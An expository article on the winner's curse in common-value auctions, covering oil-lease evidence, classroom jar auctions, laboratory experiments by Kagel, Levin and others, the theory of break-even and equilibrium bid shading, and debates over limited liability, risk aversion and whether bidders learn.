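# Winner's curse experiments and whether bidders learn from experience

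## What a common-value auction is and how its winners come to lose money

The winner's curse is a costly bidding error. It arises when several people bid on something that is worth the same to all of them, but none of them knows its value yet. Each bidder relies on an estimate, and the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to bid the most and win. The winner then often discovers that the prize is worth less than the price. Three oil-company engineers described the problem in 1971. Since the early 1980s, economists and psychologists have reproduced it in classrooms and laboratories, mostly with students and sometimes with professionals, and have argued about whether bidders learn to avoid it with practice.

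Economists distinguish private-value auctions from common-value auctions (Kagel and Levin, 2001, *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*). In a private-value auction, each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to him but not what it is worth to the others. An example is someone who wants a painting for his dining room and will never sell it. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but the bidders have different estimates of that value. The usual example is the right to drill for oil on a particular tract, since the oil is the same whichever company extracts it. Most real sales mix the two. For example, someone buying a painting to enjoy may also consider what it will sell for in ten years.

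The distinction matters because of what a bidder can learn from winning. Someone who buys a painting purely for pleasure learns that the other bidders like it less than he does, which gives him no reason to worry. The winner of the drilling rights learns that his rivals, who were all estimating the same value, seem to have estimated lower, so his own estimate may be too high.

### Five estimates of one jar of coins

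Suppose a jar holds coins worth $8.00, and five people look at it through the glass before bidding in a first-price sealed-bid auction. Each person secretly writes down one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that amount. Each has a private estimate of the jar's value, which economists call a signal. Signals are right on average, but any one of them can be too high or too low. Suppose the five signals are $5.50, $7.00, $8.00, $8.90 and $10.60. Their average is $8.00, so the group as a whole is unbiased.

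Each bidder now takes a dollar off his estimate to leave himself a profit, which is known as shading the bid. The bids are $4.50, $6.00, $7.00, $7.90 and $9.60. The person who judged the jar perfectly bid $7.00 and does not win. The highest bidder wins and pays $9.60 for $8.00 worth of coins, though he was no more careless than the others.

The auction picked out the estimate with the largest upward error. The highest of several signals is, on average, above the true value, even when the signals taken together are accurate. This selection effect of winning grows with the number of bidders. The same five estimates can be used to show this, by averaging the highest estimate across every possible group of two people, then doing the same for groups of three and four.

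| Bidders in the group | Average of the highest estimate | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.00 | $0.00 |
| 2 | $9.21 | $1.21 |
| 3 | $9.83 | $1.83 |
| 4 | $10.26 | $2.26 |
| 5 | $10.60 | $2.60 |

Bidding a dollar below one's estimate doesn't cover the winner's overestimate even with two bidders, and the shortfall grows with each bidder who joins. The overestimate also grows when the jar is harder to judge. If every error were twice as large, the top estimate would be $13.20 and the winner would have overestimated the jar's value by $5.20.

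Because a losing bid costs nothing and gains nothing, a bidder should plan only for the case in which his bid wins. He should therefore estimate what the jar is worth on the assumption that four other people have all looked at it and guessed lower. A bidder who does this before bidding will bid further below his initial estimate than he otherwise would, and the reduction will grow with the number of rivals and the likely error in the estimates.

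Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, points out that extra rivals have two opposing effects. A bidder must bid higher to win, but whoever wins is more likely to have overestimated the value. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *The Winner's Curse*, ask the reader whether to raise or lower a bid for a jar when a dozen more drinkers in a bar join the auction. Most people think first of the competition, which is a reason to bid higher. Both works also quote the engineers of 1971, who illustrated the other effect by asking how a man should feel if he has won a tract against 50 others, and answered "Ill."

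### Two meanings of one term

Writers use "winner's curse" for two different things. Many economists, especially theorists, mean the selection effect, which is the gap between what an item seems worth on a bidder's own estimate and what it is worth on average given that the bidder has won. Kagel and Levin remark that theorists who use the term this way are typically describing bidders who allow for the gap in full and lose nothing by it. Experimenters usually mean the mistake of bidding without enough allowance for the gap, together with the losses that follow. From here on, "winner's curse" has the experimenters' meaning. The selection effect is present in every common-value auction, but the winner's curse would not occur if all the bidders were fully rational.

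The mistake does not always end in a loss. Thaler distinguishes a winner who pays more than the item is worth from one who makes money but less than he expected. If the five bidders had each bid $3.00 below their estimates, the top bid would have been $7.60 and the winner would have made 40 cents. He would still have been disappointed, because his estimate had led him to expect $3.00.

### The claim about oil leases

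Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, argued in 1971 that oil firms had been earning poor returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico because the winning firm was usually the one whose geologists had been too optimistic. Many economists did not believe this, since it meant that large companies had kept making the same expensive mistake for years. The records of the lease sales could not settle the matter because nobody could observe what the bidders had known or expected.

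Two studies of the same lease sales, both reviewed by Thaler, disagree about whether the firms made money. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983) examined 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and, discounting future income at 12.5 per cent a year, found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) used a real discount rate of 5 per cent and different assumptions about oil prices, and found that the firms had made profits. They did find losses on tracts that drew seven or more bids, which is what the winner's curse would produce. But most tracts drew fewer than six, so a company could have lowered its bid by the right amount for the few rivals it expected and lost money only because more turned up. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau preferred this explanation.

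Kagel and Levin mention that the engineers' complaint could also have been a signal within a cartel, since a company that tells its competitors they have all been bidding too much is inviting them to bid less next time. To investigate further, researchers had to run an auction in which the item's true value was on record.

### The jar auctions at Boston University

*I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) describes what is, by Kagel and Levin's account, the first experiment to demonstrate the winner's curse. The subjects were 419 MBA students in 12 microeconomics classes at Boston University. Each class bid on four jars, which held 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips assigned a value of four cents each, and 400 small ones assigned two cents each. Each jar was worth $8.00, which the students did not know. The winner received the jar's value in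 money minus the bid, so a winning bid of $7.00 would earn a dollar. Because winners did not receive the objects, liking them could not explain overpaying.

For each item, a student wrote down a bid, a best estimate of the value, and a range that he was 90 per cent sure contained the value. The closest estimate in each auction earned a $2.00 prize. The experimenters also told each student how many people he was bidding against. Group size varied between auctions, from 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 26, and the experimenters arranged the order so that they could separate the effects of group size, item and position in the sequence. Students learned no results until all four auctions were over.

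The students' average estimate was $5.13, which is $2.87 below the true value of $8.00, and the typical bid was lower still. But the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01. Of the 48 auctions, 22 had an average winning bid below $8.00, 3 were between $8.00 and $9.00, and 23 were above $9.00. Bazerman and Samuelson note that if the jars had been worth the students' average estimate, the mean loss would have been $4.88.

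The experimenters calculated the "average winning bid" in these figures by finding the winning bid in every group of the stated size that could be drawn from a class, then averaging the results. In a class of 40 with groups of 10, the highest bidder in the class belongs to a quarter of all possible groups and wins every one of them. The second highest bidder wins in groups that don't include the highest, which is about 19 per cent of all possible groups, and so on down the list. This method uses every student's bid and removes the effect of chance in how students are grouped.

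A single wild bid can also greatly raise the average winning bid. If the winners of a class's four auctions would ordinarily pay about $8.00, one student who bids $40 in one of them raises the average to about $16. Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledge that their averages were sensitive to "a handful of grossly inflated bids", and the standard deviation of the 48 averages, $5.48, is large enough to support this. The size of the mean loss is therefore unreliable, but the evidence that losses occurred is stronger. No class held more than four auctions, so the 23 expensive ones must have come from at least six of the twelve classes, which is too many for one or two wild bidders to explain.

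The better evidence of a mistake in reasoning comes from the 1,676 individual bids, where a few wild entries matter less. A student whose estimate was a dollar higher bid about 53 cents more, so students with high estimates tended to win, as the selection effect requires. A student whose 90 per cent range was a dollar wider bid only three cents less. The number of rivals made no detectable difference. A student facing 25 competitors bid about the same as one facing three, although the highest of 26 estimates is likely to be much further above the average estimate than the highest of four. Bazerman and Samuelson conclude that the students based their bids on their own estimates and ignored what winning would imply about them. The data would also fit if some students bid lower against more rivals, others bid higher to beat them, and the two effects cancelled out. In both cases, bids did not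 fall on average as the groups grew, and winning bids were about 18 cents higher for each additional bidder, or roughly $4 higher in the largest groups than in the smallest.

Winning bids also rose with the students' uncertainty about an item, by $3.61 for each extra dollar in the average width of their ranges. Bazerman and Samuelson fitted an equation to the auctions that predicts, with only four bidders, a winning bid of $10.83 for the four-cent clips, the item students were least sure about, and just under $6 for the two-cent clips, the item they were surest about. But items with wide ranges also had high estimates (the correlation was 0.74), and the equation leaves the estimates out. Some of the apparent effect of uncertainty may therefore come from students thinking that those jars held more. Group size and uncertainty together account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in winning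 bids.

The jar auctions showed that winners can overpay even when the bidders are cautious and reasonably numerate, and that bidders do not protect themselves when the risk of overpaying increases.

These results did not persuade economists who thought that such a mistake could not last. The students had never met the problem before, and they bid four times without learning what any jar was worth. Kagel and Levin describe the objection that the results might reflect only the errors of complete beginners, and that the few inflated bids behind the averages would presumably disappear once the people who made them had lost money or run out of it. An oil company, by contrast, sees how much oil its well produces and bids again the next year. Testing whether the error survives practice therefore requires auctions in which bidders see the true value after every round, carry their losses forward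 and keep bidding.

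## How far below the estimate a rational bidder should bid

To tell whether bidders improve from round to round, an experimenter has to know what a good bid would have been. In the coin-jar auctions at Boston University, nobody knew in advance how far off a student's estimate was likely to be, or how far below it a sensible student should have bid. Kagel and Levin solved this problem by giving bidders estimates whose likely error was known.

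### The standard laboratory auction

The item in these auctions is imaginary. In each round, the experimenter draws its true value from a wide range, with every value equally likely, and then draws a separate signal for each bidder from the amounts within a fixed distance, ε, of the true value. Casari, Ham and Kagel (2005), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects, and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, used a range of $50 to $950 and an ε of $15. If the true value is $500, each signal is equally likely to be any amount between $485 and $515. The bidding follows the same first-price sealed-bid rules as in the jar auctions.

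Bidders know the range, the size of ε and the number of rivals, but not the true value or one another's signals. A bidder with a signal of $500 knows that the item is worth between $485 and $515, and based on his signal alone, every value in that interval is equally likely. The average is $500, so that is the naive bid.

Signals near the ends of the range carry extra information. Someone with a signal of $52 knows the value lies between $50 and $67, because no item is worth less than $50. This affects only about one signal in 30, and the formulas below apply to the rest.

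### The break-even bid

Suppose six bidders receive signals in a round with ε = $15, so the signals fall at random in a $30 interval centred on the true value. Six random points divide an interval into seven pieces with the same average length, which here is $30/7, or $4.29. The highest signal is therefore $4.29 below the top of the interval on average. The top is $15 above the true value, so the highest signal exceeds the true value by $10.71 on average. By the same reasoning, the highest of n signals exceeds the true value by an average of ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

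A bidder faces this problem in reverse, because he knows his signal and wants to know the value. Call his signal x. If the item were worth x + ε, his signal would be the lowest that anyone could receive, and it could not be the highest of the group. If the item were worth x − ε, his signal would be the highest possible and certain to beat the others. In between, let t be the distance from the bottom of the interval up to his signal. The chance that one rival has a lower signal is t/2ε, and the chance that all n − 1 rivals do is (t/2ε) multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Low values of the item thus become much more likely than high ones once he assumes that he holds the top signal. Weighting every possible value by this chance gives an expected value of

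x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

This is the break-even bid. A bidder who holds the highest signal and pays this amount earns zero on average. Kagel and Levin point out that the correction is large, at 60 per cent of ε with four bidders and 75 per cent with seven.

| Bidders | Break-even shading, as a share of ε | Break-even shading if ε = $15 | Winner's average profit if everyone shades by $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
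| 2 | 33% | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 4 | 60% | $9.00 | $6.00 |
| 6 | 71% | $10.71 | $4.29 |
| 7 | 75% | $11.25 | $3.75 |
| 20 | 90% | $13.57 | $1.43 |

Six naive bidders would all bid their signals, and the winner would lose $10.71 on average. He would make money only if all six signals fell below the true value, which happens once in 64 auctions. If all six instead bid $10.71 below their signals, the winner would break even on average, though he would lose money in about 60 per cent of auctions. Those losses could never exceed $4.29, and larger but less frequent gains would offset them.

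### Why the equilibrium bid is lower

Kagel and Levin observe that a bidder who corrects only for the selection effect breaks even on average, so he gains by bidding a little less. The wins he misses would have earned him nothing on average, and the wins he keeps now bring a profit. Competition limits how far he should go, since a bidder who bids too low lets rivals outbid him cheaply.

To find where these forces balance, suppose that all six bidders shade by the same amount and one of them considers raising his bid by 10 cents. He would have won one auction in six anyway, and in those he now pays 10 cents more, which costs him 1.67 cents per auction on average. In return he wins the auctions that he would have lost by less than 10 cents, about one in 300. In those auctions his signal is practically tied for the highest. An item on which he ties for the highest of six signals is worth $10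 less than his signal on average. (A tie is slightly better news than an outright win, because one rival agrees with him.)

If everyone shades by $10.71, the extra wins earn 71 cents each, or about a quarter of a cent per auction. That is less than the 1.67 cents they cost, so bidders gain by bidding lower. If everyone shades by $20, the extra wins earn $10 each, or 3.33 cents per auction, so bidders gain by raising their bids. At $15, the extra wins earn $5 each, or 1.67 cents per auction, which exactly covers the cost, so nobody gains by changing. Rasmusen (2006), in *Auctions*, uses a general version of this comparison to show that nobody gains by changing when everyone shades by ε, whatever the number of bidders. The equilibrium bid is therefore x − ε, and in the example the winner earns $4.29 on average.

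Kagel and Levin credit Robert Wilson (1977) with the first equilibrium solution for these auctions. In the laboratory design, the exact formula is x − ε plus a small amount that shrinks as the signal moves away from the bottom of the range. With six bidders in Casari and colleagues' design, this amount is $4.29 at a signal of $65, 58 cents at $75 and 8 cents at $85. The exact formula is easy to get wrong. In *Supplement to “Level-k Auctions”*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) thank Kagel, Levin and a third economist for correcting a slip in their own calculation, which had convinced them that Kagel and Levin's formula contained a minor error.

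The approximate rule of bidding x − ε is much simpler, because x − ε is also the lowest value the item can have, so a bidder who follows the rule cannot lose money. In Kagel and Levin's auctions, the experimenters calculated this lower limit for each bidder, which gave him a number very close to the equilibrium bid. This makes good results harder to interpret, because someone who refuses to risk a loss but has never thought about what winning implies will bid nearly the same as someone who has solved the whole problem.

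### What extra rivals should change

In the standard design, extra rivals don't change how far below the estimate a rational bidder should bid, because the larger selection effect and the stronger competition cancel out. Going from four bidders to seven raises the shading needed to break even from $9.00 to $11.25 and lowers the winner's expected profit from $6.00 to $3.75, so the total shading stays at $15.

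Under these rules, a bidder is therefore right to ignore the number of rivals, and bidding more as rivals join is a mistake. The students in the jar auctions also kept their bids roughly unchanged as the groups grew. That is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it first appears, although their errors did not follow the laboratory pattern and theory gives no exact figure for them. Their losses are better evidence of bad reasoning than their unchanged bids.

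A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, separates the two reasons to bid below the estimate. A bidder who raises his bid doesn't raise the price he pays, so he doesn't need to hold back a profit margin and only has to correct for the selection effect. In equilibrium he bids ε(n − 2)/n below his estimate, which is $7.50 with four bidders and $10.00 with six when ε = $15. Rational bids must fall as rivals join, which gives experimenters a cleaner test than the first-price auction does.

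The price also becomes more accurate as the number of bidders rises. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) describes conditions under which the winning bid in a large first-price auction comes close to the true value even if no single bidder can estimate it well. With 100 rational bidders and ε = $15, the winning bid in the laboratory design would average 30 cents below the true value, although any one signal can be off by as much as $15.

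### Why an honest seller should earn more

Milgrom and Weber asked whether a seller who knows something about the item and can commit in advance to a disclosure policy should conceal the information, publish only the good news, publish a rough summary or publish everything. Assuming that bidders are alike apart from their signals, they proved that full disclosure brings the highest expected price, a result they summarized as "Honesty is the best policy." Publishing only the good news fails because bidders who know the policy treat silence as bad news. A rough summary leaves out information that would raise the expected price further if published.

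A truthful appraisal tends to raise the bids of rational losers, even though it is as likely to disappoint as to please. Each bidder bids as though his signal were the highest, and because all but one are wrong, the others have marked the item down too far.

In Kagel and Levin's version of the test, the experimenter announces the lowest signal. If a bidder assumes that his own signal is the highest, his best estimate is then the midpoint of the two. The signals in between add no information when errors are uniform. Suppose the true value is $500 and the six signals are at their average positions, with the lowest at $489.29. The other five bidders would revise their estimates as follows.

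| Signal | Expected value if this signal is the highest | The same, after the lowest signal is announced |
|---|---|---|
| $493.57 | $482.86 | $491.43 |
| $497.86 | $487.14 | $493.57 |
| $502.14 | $491.43 | $495.71 |
| $506.43 | $495.71 | $497.86 |
| $510.71 | $500.00 | $500.00 |

Four of the five bidders learn that the item is worth more than they had assumed, and they raise their bids. The bidder with the highest signal learns nothing about the item's value, but he knows the others are now bidding higher and must raise his bid to keep winning. According to Kagel and Levin, the announcement cuts the winner's expected profit by about half, which here moves roughly $2 from the winner to the seller. The calculation requires the bidder with the lowest signal to bid exactly that signal. Kagel and Levin's 1986 benchmark was incorrect because it omitted this restriction. The corrected benchmark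 predicts a larger gain for the seller.

Milgrom and Weber apply similar reasoning to the choice of auction. Bidders in an ascending auction see one another drop out, so they learn roughly what the others' signals were. In Rasmusen's example with four bidders and an error range of $50, the winner's average profit is $20 in a first-price auction, $15 in a second-price auction and $10 in an ascending auction where everyone can see who drops out.

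Publishing the seller's information does not always raise the price. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction*, found cases where it lowers the price when one bidder is better informed than another. The prediction that it raises the price also assumes that bidders have already allowed for the selection effect. A naive bidder with a signal of $510.71 believes that the item is worth $510.71, so when he hears that the lowest signal was $489.29, he cuts his estimate to $500 and may well bid less. An honest announcement can therefore reduce the seller's revenue if winners are naive, and experimenters can detect the error by checking whether revenue rises or falls.

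### What the benchmark assumes

The calculations treat bidders as risk-neutral, which means they care only about average profit. To them, an even chance of winning or losing $10 is as good as no gamble at all. Most people dislike such gambles. In a private-value auction, a bidder who dislikes risk bids higher to improve his chance of winning. Casari and colleagues explain that this need not be true in common-value auctions, where any bid above x − ε could lose money. They add that a risk-averse bidder has no reason to bid above the break-even amount, because such a bid loses money on average.

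The design also makes bidders' errors independent, whereas oil companies that relied on the same seismic survey would share some of their error. A bidder can't infer a shared error from winning, so the right correction depends on the part of the error that differs between bidders.

The most doubtful assumption is symmetry, that all bidders use the same rule. Casari and colleagues reject it for their own subjects, who differed in how much they shaded. Rasmusen argues that a rational bidder whose rivals overbid should shade more than usual, because anyone who beats an overoptimistic rival has very probably overestimated the value himself. He is right about the selection effect. Against five naive rivals, a bidder in the ε = $15 example needs to shade by $12.50 to break even, compared with $10.71 when all six shade alike.

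A bidder's best reply to rivals who shade by less than ε is still to shade by ε. Casari and colleagues cite Kagel and Richard's *Super-Experienced Bidders in First-Price Common-Value Auctions* (2001) for this finding, and Crawford and Iriberri derive the same answer for rivals who bid their signals.

A bidder with a signal of $500 knows that the item is worth between $485 and $515. Bidding $481 for an item worth $501 is the same gamble as bidding $480 for an item worth $500. The profit on winning is $20 either way, and the chance of winning is the same because the rivals' signals move up with the value. Raising the bid from $480 to $481 therefore changes only the cases at the two ends of the range. The bidder gives up the cases in which he bids $480 for an item worth almost $515, but he would never have won those, since every rival would have bid more. He gains cases equivalent to bidding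 $480 for an item worth between $484 and $485, which are profitable when he wins. Each further increase also adds profitable cases until the bid reaches $485. Beyond that point the added cases are losses, so $485 is his best bid. The amount by which the rivals shade does not affect this answer, provided that it is less than ε, which is $15 here.

In a second-price auction, nothing offsets the stronger selection effect, so Rasmusen's advice holds. With six bidders and ε = $15, Crawford and Iriberri's formulas imply that the best reply to naive rivals is to bid $12 below the estimate, rather than the equilibrium $10.

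A rational bidder shading his bid correctly in a first-price auction against five naive overbidders would win about one auction in 384 and earn about $2 when he did. He would still do better than the others, who would lose money when they won.

An experimenter using the standard design can therefore compare the shading in each bid with two amounts, the break-even amount and ε. A bidder with the highest signal who shades by less than the break-even amount can expect to lose money. One who shades by more than that but less than ε may make a profit, though he would do better to bid lower. Economists can calculate both amounts before anyone bids, but not how much a student with a signal of $500 and a few dollars of starting money will shade, so Kagel and Levin ran the auctions to find out.

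## What student bidders do in laboratory auctions

Kagel and Levin's auctions follow the standard design. Subjects bid for cash many times in one sitting and see the result of each auction before the next one begins, so the objection to the coin jar experiments, that nobody learned anything between bids, does not apply.

### How a session runs

Each bidder starts with a cash balance from the experimenters. Profits add to it and losses reduce it. A bidder whose balance drops below zero is bankrupt and may not bid again, and the others take home their final balance. Because bankruptcies would shrink the groups, the experimenters often recruit spare bidders and use a random draw or a fixed rotation to decide who sits out each auction.

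Before the auctions for real money, the experimenters show examples of signals scattered around a true value and run a few practice auctions. In each auction, they tell each bidder his own signal and the least and most the item could be worth. Once everyone has bid, they post all the bids from highest to lowest, the signal behind each one, the true value, and the winner's profit or loss. Even a bidder who never wins can see over many rounds that the highest signal is usually well above the true value.

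### The first nine auctions

Kagel, Levin, Battalio and Meyer (1989) ran eleven sessions with people who had never taken part in such an auction. Kagel and Levin give the results of the first nine auctions in each session. Winners lost $2.57 on average, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. Only 17 of the 99 winners made money. In ten of the eleven sessions the average winner lost money, and in seven of those the loss was too large to put down to chance. In the other session the average winner made 32 cents.

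In these auctions, 59 per cent of all bids and 82 per cent of winning bids were above the break-even bid. The losses therefore can't be explained by a few wild bids, which could have produced most of the average loss in the jar auctions. Kagel and Levin report that about 40 per cent of the subjects went bankrupt, though the simple average of their eleven session figures is nearer 34 per cent.

The bidder with the highest signal won only 60 per cent of the time. In the other auctions, someone with a lower signal won because bidders shaded their bids by different amounts. Auctions of this kind therefore tend to select the least cautious bidder as well as the most optimistic estimate, and a winner can suffer from both.

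### Returning bidders and larger groups

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, studied bidders who had already taken part in at least one session. These bidders did much better than beginners, and a later section discusses how much of the improvement was learning. In groups of three or four, winners earned $4.32 per auction, 58 per cent of the $7.48 predicted in equilibrium. In the abstract, Kagel and Levin call the equilibrium model accurate for small groups, which overstates the fit.

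In groups of six or seven, winners lost 54 cents on average, but equilibrium bidding would have earned them $4.82. Some fall in profit from small to large groups was inevitable because more rivals compete it away, but the predicted fall was $2.66 and the actual fall was $4.86. Three series of auctions allow a closer comparison because each ran in both small and large groups.

| Series | Average profit with 4 bidders (equilibrium) | Average profit with 5–7 bidders (equilibrium) | Winning bids above break-even, small groups | Winning bids above break-even, large groups |
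|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7.53 ($6.51) | −$2.92 ($3.64) | 14% | 64% |
| 7 | $5.83 ($8.56) | $1.89 ($4.70) | 11% | 22% |
| 8 | $1.70 ($6.38) | −$2.74 ($5.03) | 39% | 71% |

In series 7, profit fell by almost exactly the predicted amount. In the other two series, it fell by more than three times as much.

Bidders lose money in large groups partly because a discount that is profitable in a small group can be too small in a large one. With ε = $15, if everyone bids $10 below their estimate, the winner earns $1 on average with four bidders and loses $1.25 with seven. Kagel and Levin's regressions on individual bids show that people also bid higher as rivals joined, although the equilibrium bid in this design hardly moves. They seem to have noticed the stronger competition but missed that winning against more rivals makes it more likely that they overestimated the item's value.

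Second-price auctions provide the cleaner test, because rational bids in them must fall as the number of bidders grows. Kagel, Levin and Harstad (1995) ran this test and found no change in bids.

In a comment on Kagel and Levin (1986), Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999) objected that the paper had overstated the curse among experienced bidders because it had not tested whether bids were significantly above the break-even level. They ran three such tests and found no general sign of a significant curse in small or large groups, reporting only "some limited evidence" in the large ones. They have a point about the losses, since an average of −54 cents is not significantly different from zero. But a winner who breaks even when he could earn $4.82 is still bidding too much, and the tests do not explain why bidders who had learned to make money against three rivals stopped doing so against six.

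### When the experimenter announces the lowest signal

In some auctions Kagel and Levin announced the lowest signal to everyone. Milgrom and Weber had explained why rational bidders should respond by bidding more, which would raise the seller's revenue. In groups of three or four, the announcement raised revenue by 38 per cent of the predicted increase. In groups of six or seven, it lowered revenue by $1.79 per auction, although the theory predicted a rise of $1.78.

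The reversal is a sign of the winner's curse, because the announcement tends to raise the estimates of bidders who have allowed for the selection effect and lower the estimate of a winner who has not. In the earlier example of six signals around a true value of $500, if all six bidders are naive and shade by $5, the top bidder, whose signal is $510.71, pays $505.71. If he hears the lowest signal before bidding, he cuts his estimate to $500 and, shading by the same $5, bids $495. The seller receives $10.71 less, and the winner makes money. The students in the large groups were less naive, but enough of them had been too optimistic for the downward corrections to outweigh the upward ones. Kagel and Levin compared these auctions with matching ones without an announcement, and found that the predicted rise in revenue depended on whether the matching auctions had shown a winner's curse.

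Cox and colleagues also found the mistake in the 1986 benchmark. They showed that the bidder with the lowest signal can do slightly better by bidding above that signal. With six bidders and ε = $15, the bid in their proof is $6 above his signal, and their formula implies an average gain of about a cent per auction. They advised announcing an extra signal drawn at random, which leaves all the bidders in the same position. The mistake makes the exact size of the 1986 gap between prediction and result unreliable, but the reversal still holds because correcting the benchmark only raises the prediction.

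Levin, Kagel and Richard (1996) found the same reversal without any announcement. They compared first-price auctions with ascending ones, where bidders get information from the prices at which others drop out. With four inexperienced bidders and ε = $6, the ascending auction brought the seller $1.54 less than the first-price auction, when it should have brought $1.54 more. With seven bidders it brought $1.98 less, when it should have brought 10 cents more.

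Kagel and Levin connect these results with a puzzling pattern in the returns on oil leases. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found that firms bidding on a tract next to a proven field earned more than they did on unexplored tracts, even when a rival already leased the neighbouring tract. This is surprising because the rival knew more about the site, whereas nobody had an advantage on unexplored tracts. Kagel and Levin suggest that the large amount of information that leaks out once drilling starts next door corrected the overoptimism that had depressed returns elsewhere. The leading alternative is that firms accept a low return on an unexplored tract because a discovery there gives them private knowledge about the land around it. The laboratory results make the first explanation more believable but cannot rule out the second.

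### Limited liability for losses

Hansen and Lott (1991), in another comment under the same title, argued that the students might have been bidding rationally, because nobody could lose more than his cash balance. Suppose a bidder has a signal of $500, an ε of $15 and nothing left in his balance. If he wins with a bid of $500 and the item is worth $490, he owes $10 that he cannot pay, so he leaves. If the item is worth $510, he keeps the $10 profit. Since he doesn't pay for his losses, the only drawback of a higher bid is a smaller profit when he wins an item worth more than he bid.

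Kagel and Levin replied in the same year that almost none of their bidders had been in that position. The equilibrium bid is almost the lowest value the item can have, so someone who bids $4.50 above it can lose at most $4.50. If he has that much in his balance, he bears the whole loss himself. If he bids even higher, he pays the extra amount every time he wins, but escapes part of the loss only when the item turns out to be worth close to its minimum. In Kagel and Levin's simulations of auctions with four and seven bidders, an ε of $30 and balances of $4.50, no bidder could gain by leaving the equilibrium bid. Of their 50 actual bidders, 48 always had at least $4.50.

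Two other facts count against Hansen and Lott's limited-liability explanation. Limited liability should produce the most overbidding in small groups, where a higher bid does most to improve the chance of winning, but the students overbid most in large ones. A bankrupt bidder also loses his place in every later auction, which gives someone with a low balance a reason to be careful. The case against Hansen and Lott is weaker for beginners, because so many of them went bankrupt that some must have been bidding with very little to lose.

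Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*, made bidders liable for their losses. Their subjects, undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology, agreed to work off any debt at $10 an hour. A second auction, run at the same time, gave them other income to offset their losses. Only one student finished in debt, and he worked for about an hour to pay off $8.

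With seven bidders and ε = $30, winners in the two buying sessions lost an average of $1.67 and $3.60 per auction. In equilibrium they would have earned $11.13 and $8.85. Nearly all the losses came in the first ten auctions, when winners lost around $8 on average.

Lind and Plott also reversed the auction so that nobody could go bankrupt. Each student owned an item of unknown value and named a price for it. The student with the lowest price sold his item for that amount, and the others kept theirs and received its value in cash. The equivalent mistake is to sell too cheaply, and the winners did so in 46 of 92 auctions, though a seller using the equilibrium rule would almost never have done so. To keep costs down, Lind and Plott paid in an invented currency, and the average winner gained or lost only about two cents. One session also included many attempts at collusion. The selling auctions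 show that the error can occur without the risk of bankruptcy, but they are weak evidence of how hard people try to avoid it when more money is at stake.

Lind and Plott tested four models of bidding, ranging from fully rational to fully naive, and could reject all of them. The rational model fitted best, which they called a puzzle because it predicts no winner's curse. Their estimates suggest that differences between bidders explain it. The typical buyer bid about $23 below their signal, and the break-even reduction for seven bidders with ε = $30 is $22.50. The average bid was therefore much closer to the equilibrium than to the naive bid, and winners would roughly have broken even if everyone had bid $23 below their signal. But the buyers who reduced their bids least won more than their share of auctions. In 14 of the 37 buying auctions, the winner did not hold the highest signal.

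Many bidders overbid. Of the 28 who won at least twice, 20 lost money on at least half of their wins.

Cox, Dinkin and Smith tested limited liability more directly in a 1998 working paper, which Kagel and Levin review. In one treatment they reset each student's balance before every auction to an amount large enough to prevent bankruptcy, even if the student bid well above their signal. If Hansen and Lott were right, these students should have bid less than those who could go bankrupt. Across all the data, the two groups' bids did not differ significantly. Among experienced bidders, after dropping sessions in which anyone with a negative balance habitually bid high, the students who could not go bankrupt bid significantly more. The payment method may explain part of that difference, since students in this treatment were paid for only a few of the auctions and may have taken the rest less seriously.

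Holt and Sherman (2000), in *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, addressed both limited liability and dislike of risk in one experiment. They paired 24 students at random and gave each a private number between $0.00 and $9.99. The prize was worth the average of the pair's numbers. In equilibrium each student bids half their own number, and Holt and Sherman proved that this holds however much the bidders dislike risk. A student with $4.00 should bid $2.00, but the line they fitted to the bids puts the typical bid at about $3.00.

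When both students use the same rule, the one with the higher number wins, so the loser's number averages half the winner's. A student who wins with a number of $4.00 should expect a rival's number of about $2.00 and a prize of $3.00, which leaves no profit. Nobody's balance fell below $11.92, which is more than any prize could be worth, so limited liability cannot have caused the overbidding. Dislike of risk can't have caused it alone either, but the bids did fit a model of bidders who dislike risk and also ignore what winning implies.

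There is strong evidence that limited liability was not the main cause of overbidding in these experiments, because overbidding persisted in designs that used different methods to remove the incentive limited liability creates. It may still affect bids in other auctions.

### The pleasure of winning

People may also overbid because they enjoy winning. A bidder who values winning itself at two dollars bids as though the item were worth two dollars more, so it would be odd to call his losses a mistake.

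Holt and Sherman examined this in 1994 with a version of the takeover task, in which one person bids for a firm whose owner knows its value and sells only if the bid covers that value. Suppose the firm is worth 50 per cent more to the bidder than to the owner. If the owner's value is equally likely to be anything from $1 to $7, the best bid is $2.00. A bidder who assumes that he will get an average firm whatever he bids will offer $3.50 and lose about 12 cents per purchase on average. If the range is only $1 to $2, the best bid is still $2.00, but the same bidder will offer about $1.63, which is too low because he overlooks that a higher bid also brings in better firms.

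Holt and Sherman's experiment included versions where naive bids are too high and versions where they are too low. The bids fitted the naive model better than the rational one. A love of winning would have pushed bids up in both versions, so Kagel and Levin conclude that the result rules out the thrill of winning as the cause of the curse.

Avery and Kagel (1997) ran a two-person auction in which each bidder saw one number between $1 and $4. The item was worth the sum of the two numbers, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The equilibrium bid is twice one's own number. A naive bidder instead adds $2.50, the average of the other bidder's number, to his own, so he bids too much when his number is low and too little when it is high. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), which uses these data, reports that this naive pattern was more common among inexperienced bidders.

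The revenue results support the same conclusion. If the students in the large groups had correctly allowed for the selection effect and then added a fixed amount because they enjoyed winning, announcing the lowest signal would still have raised their bids.

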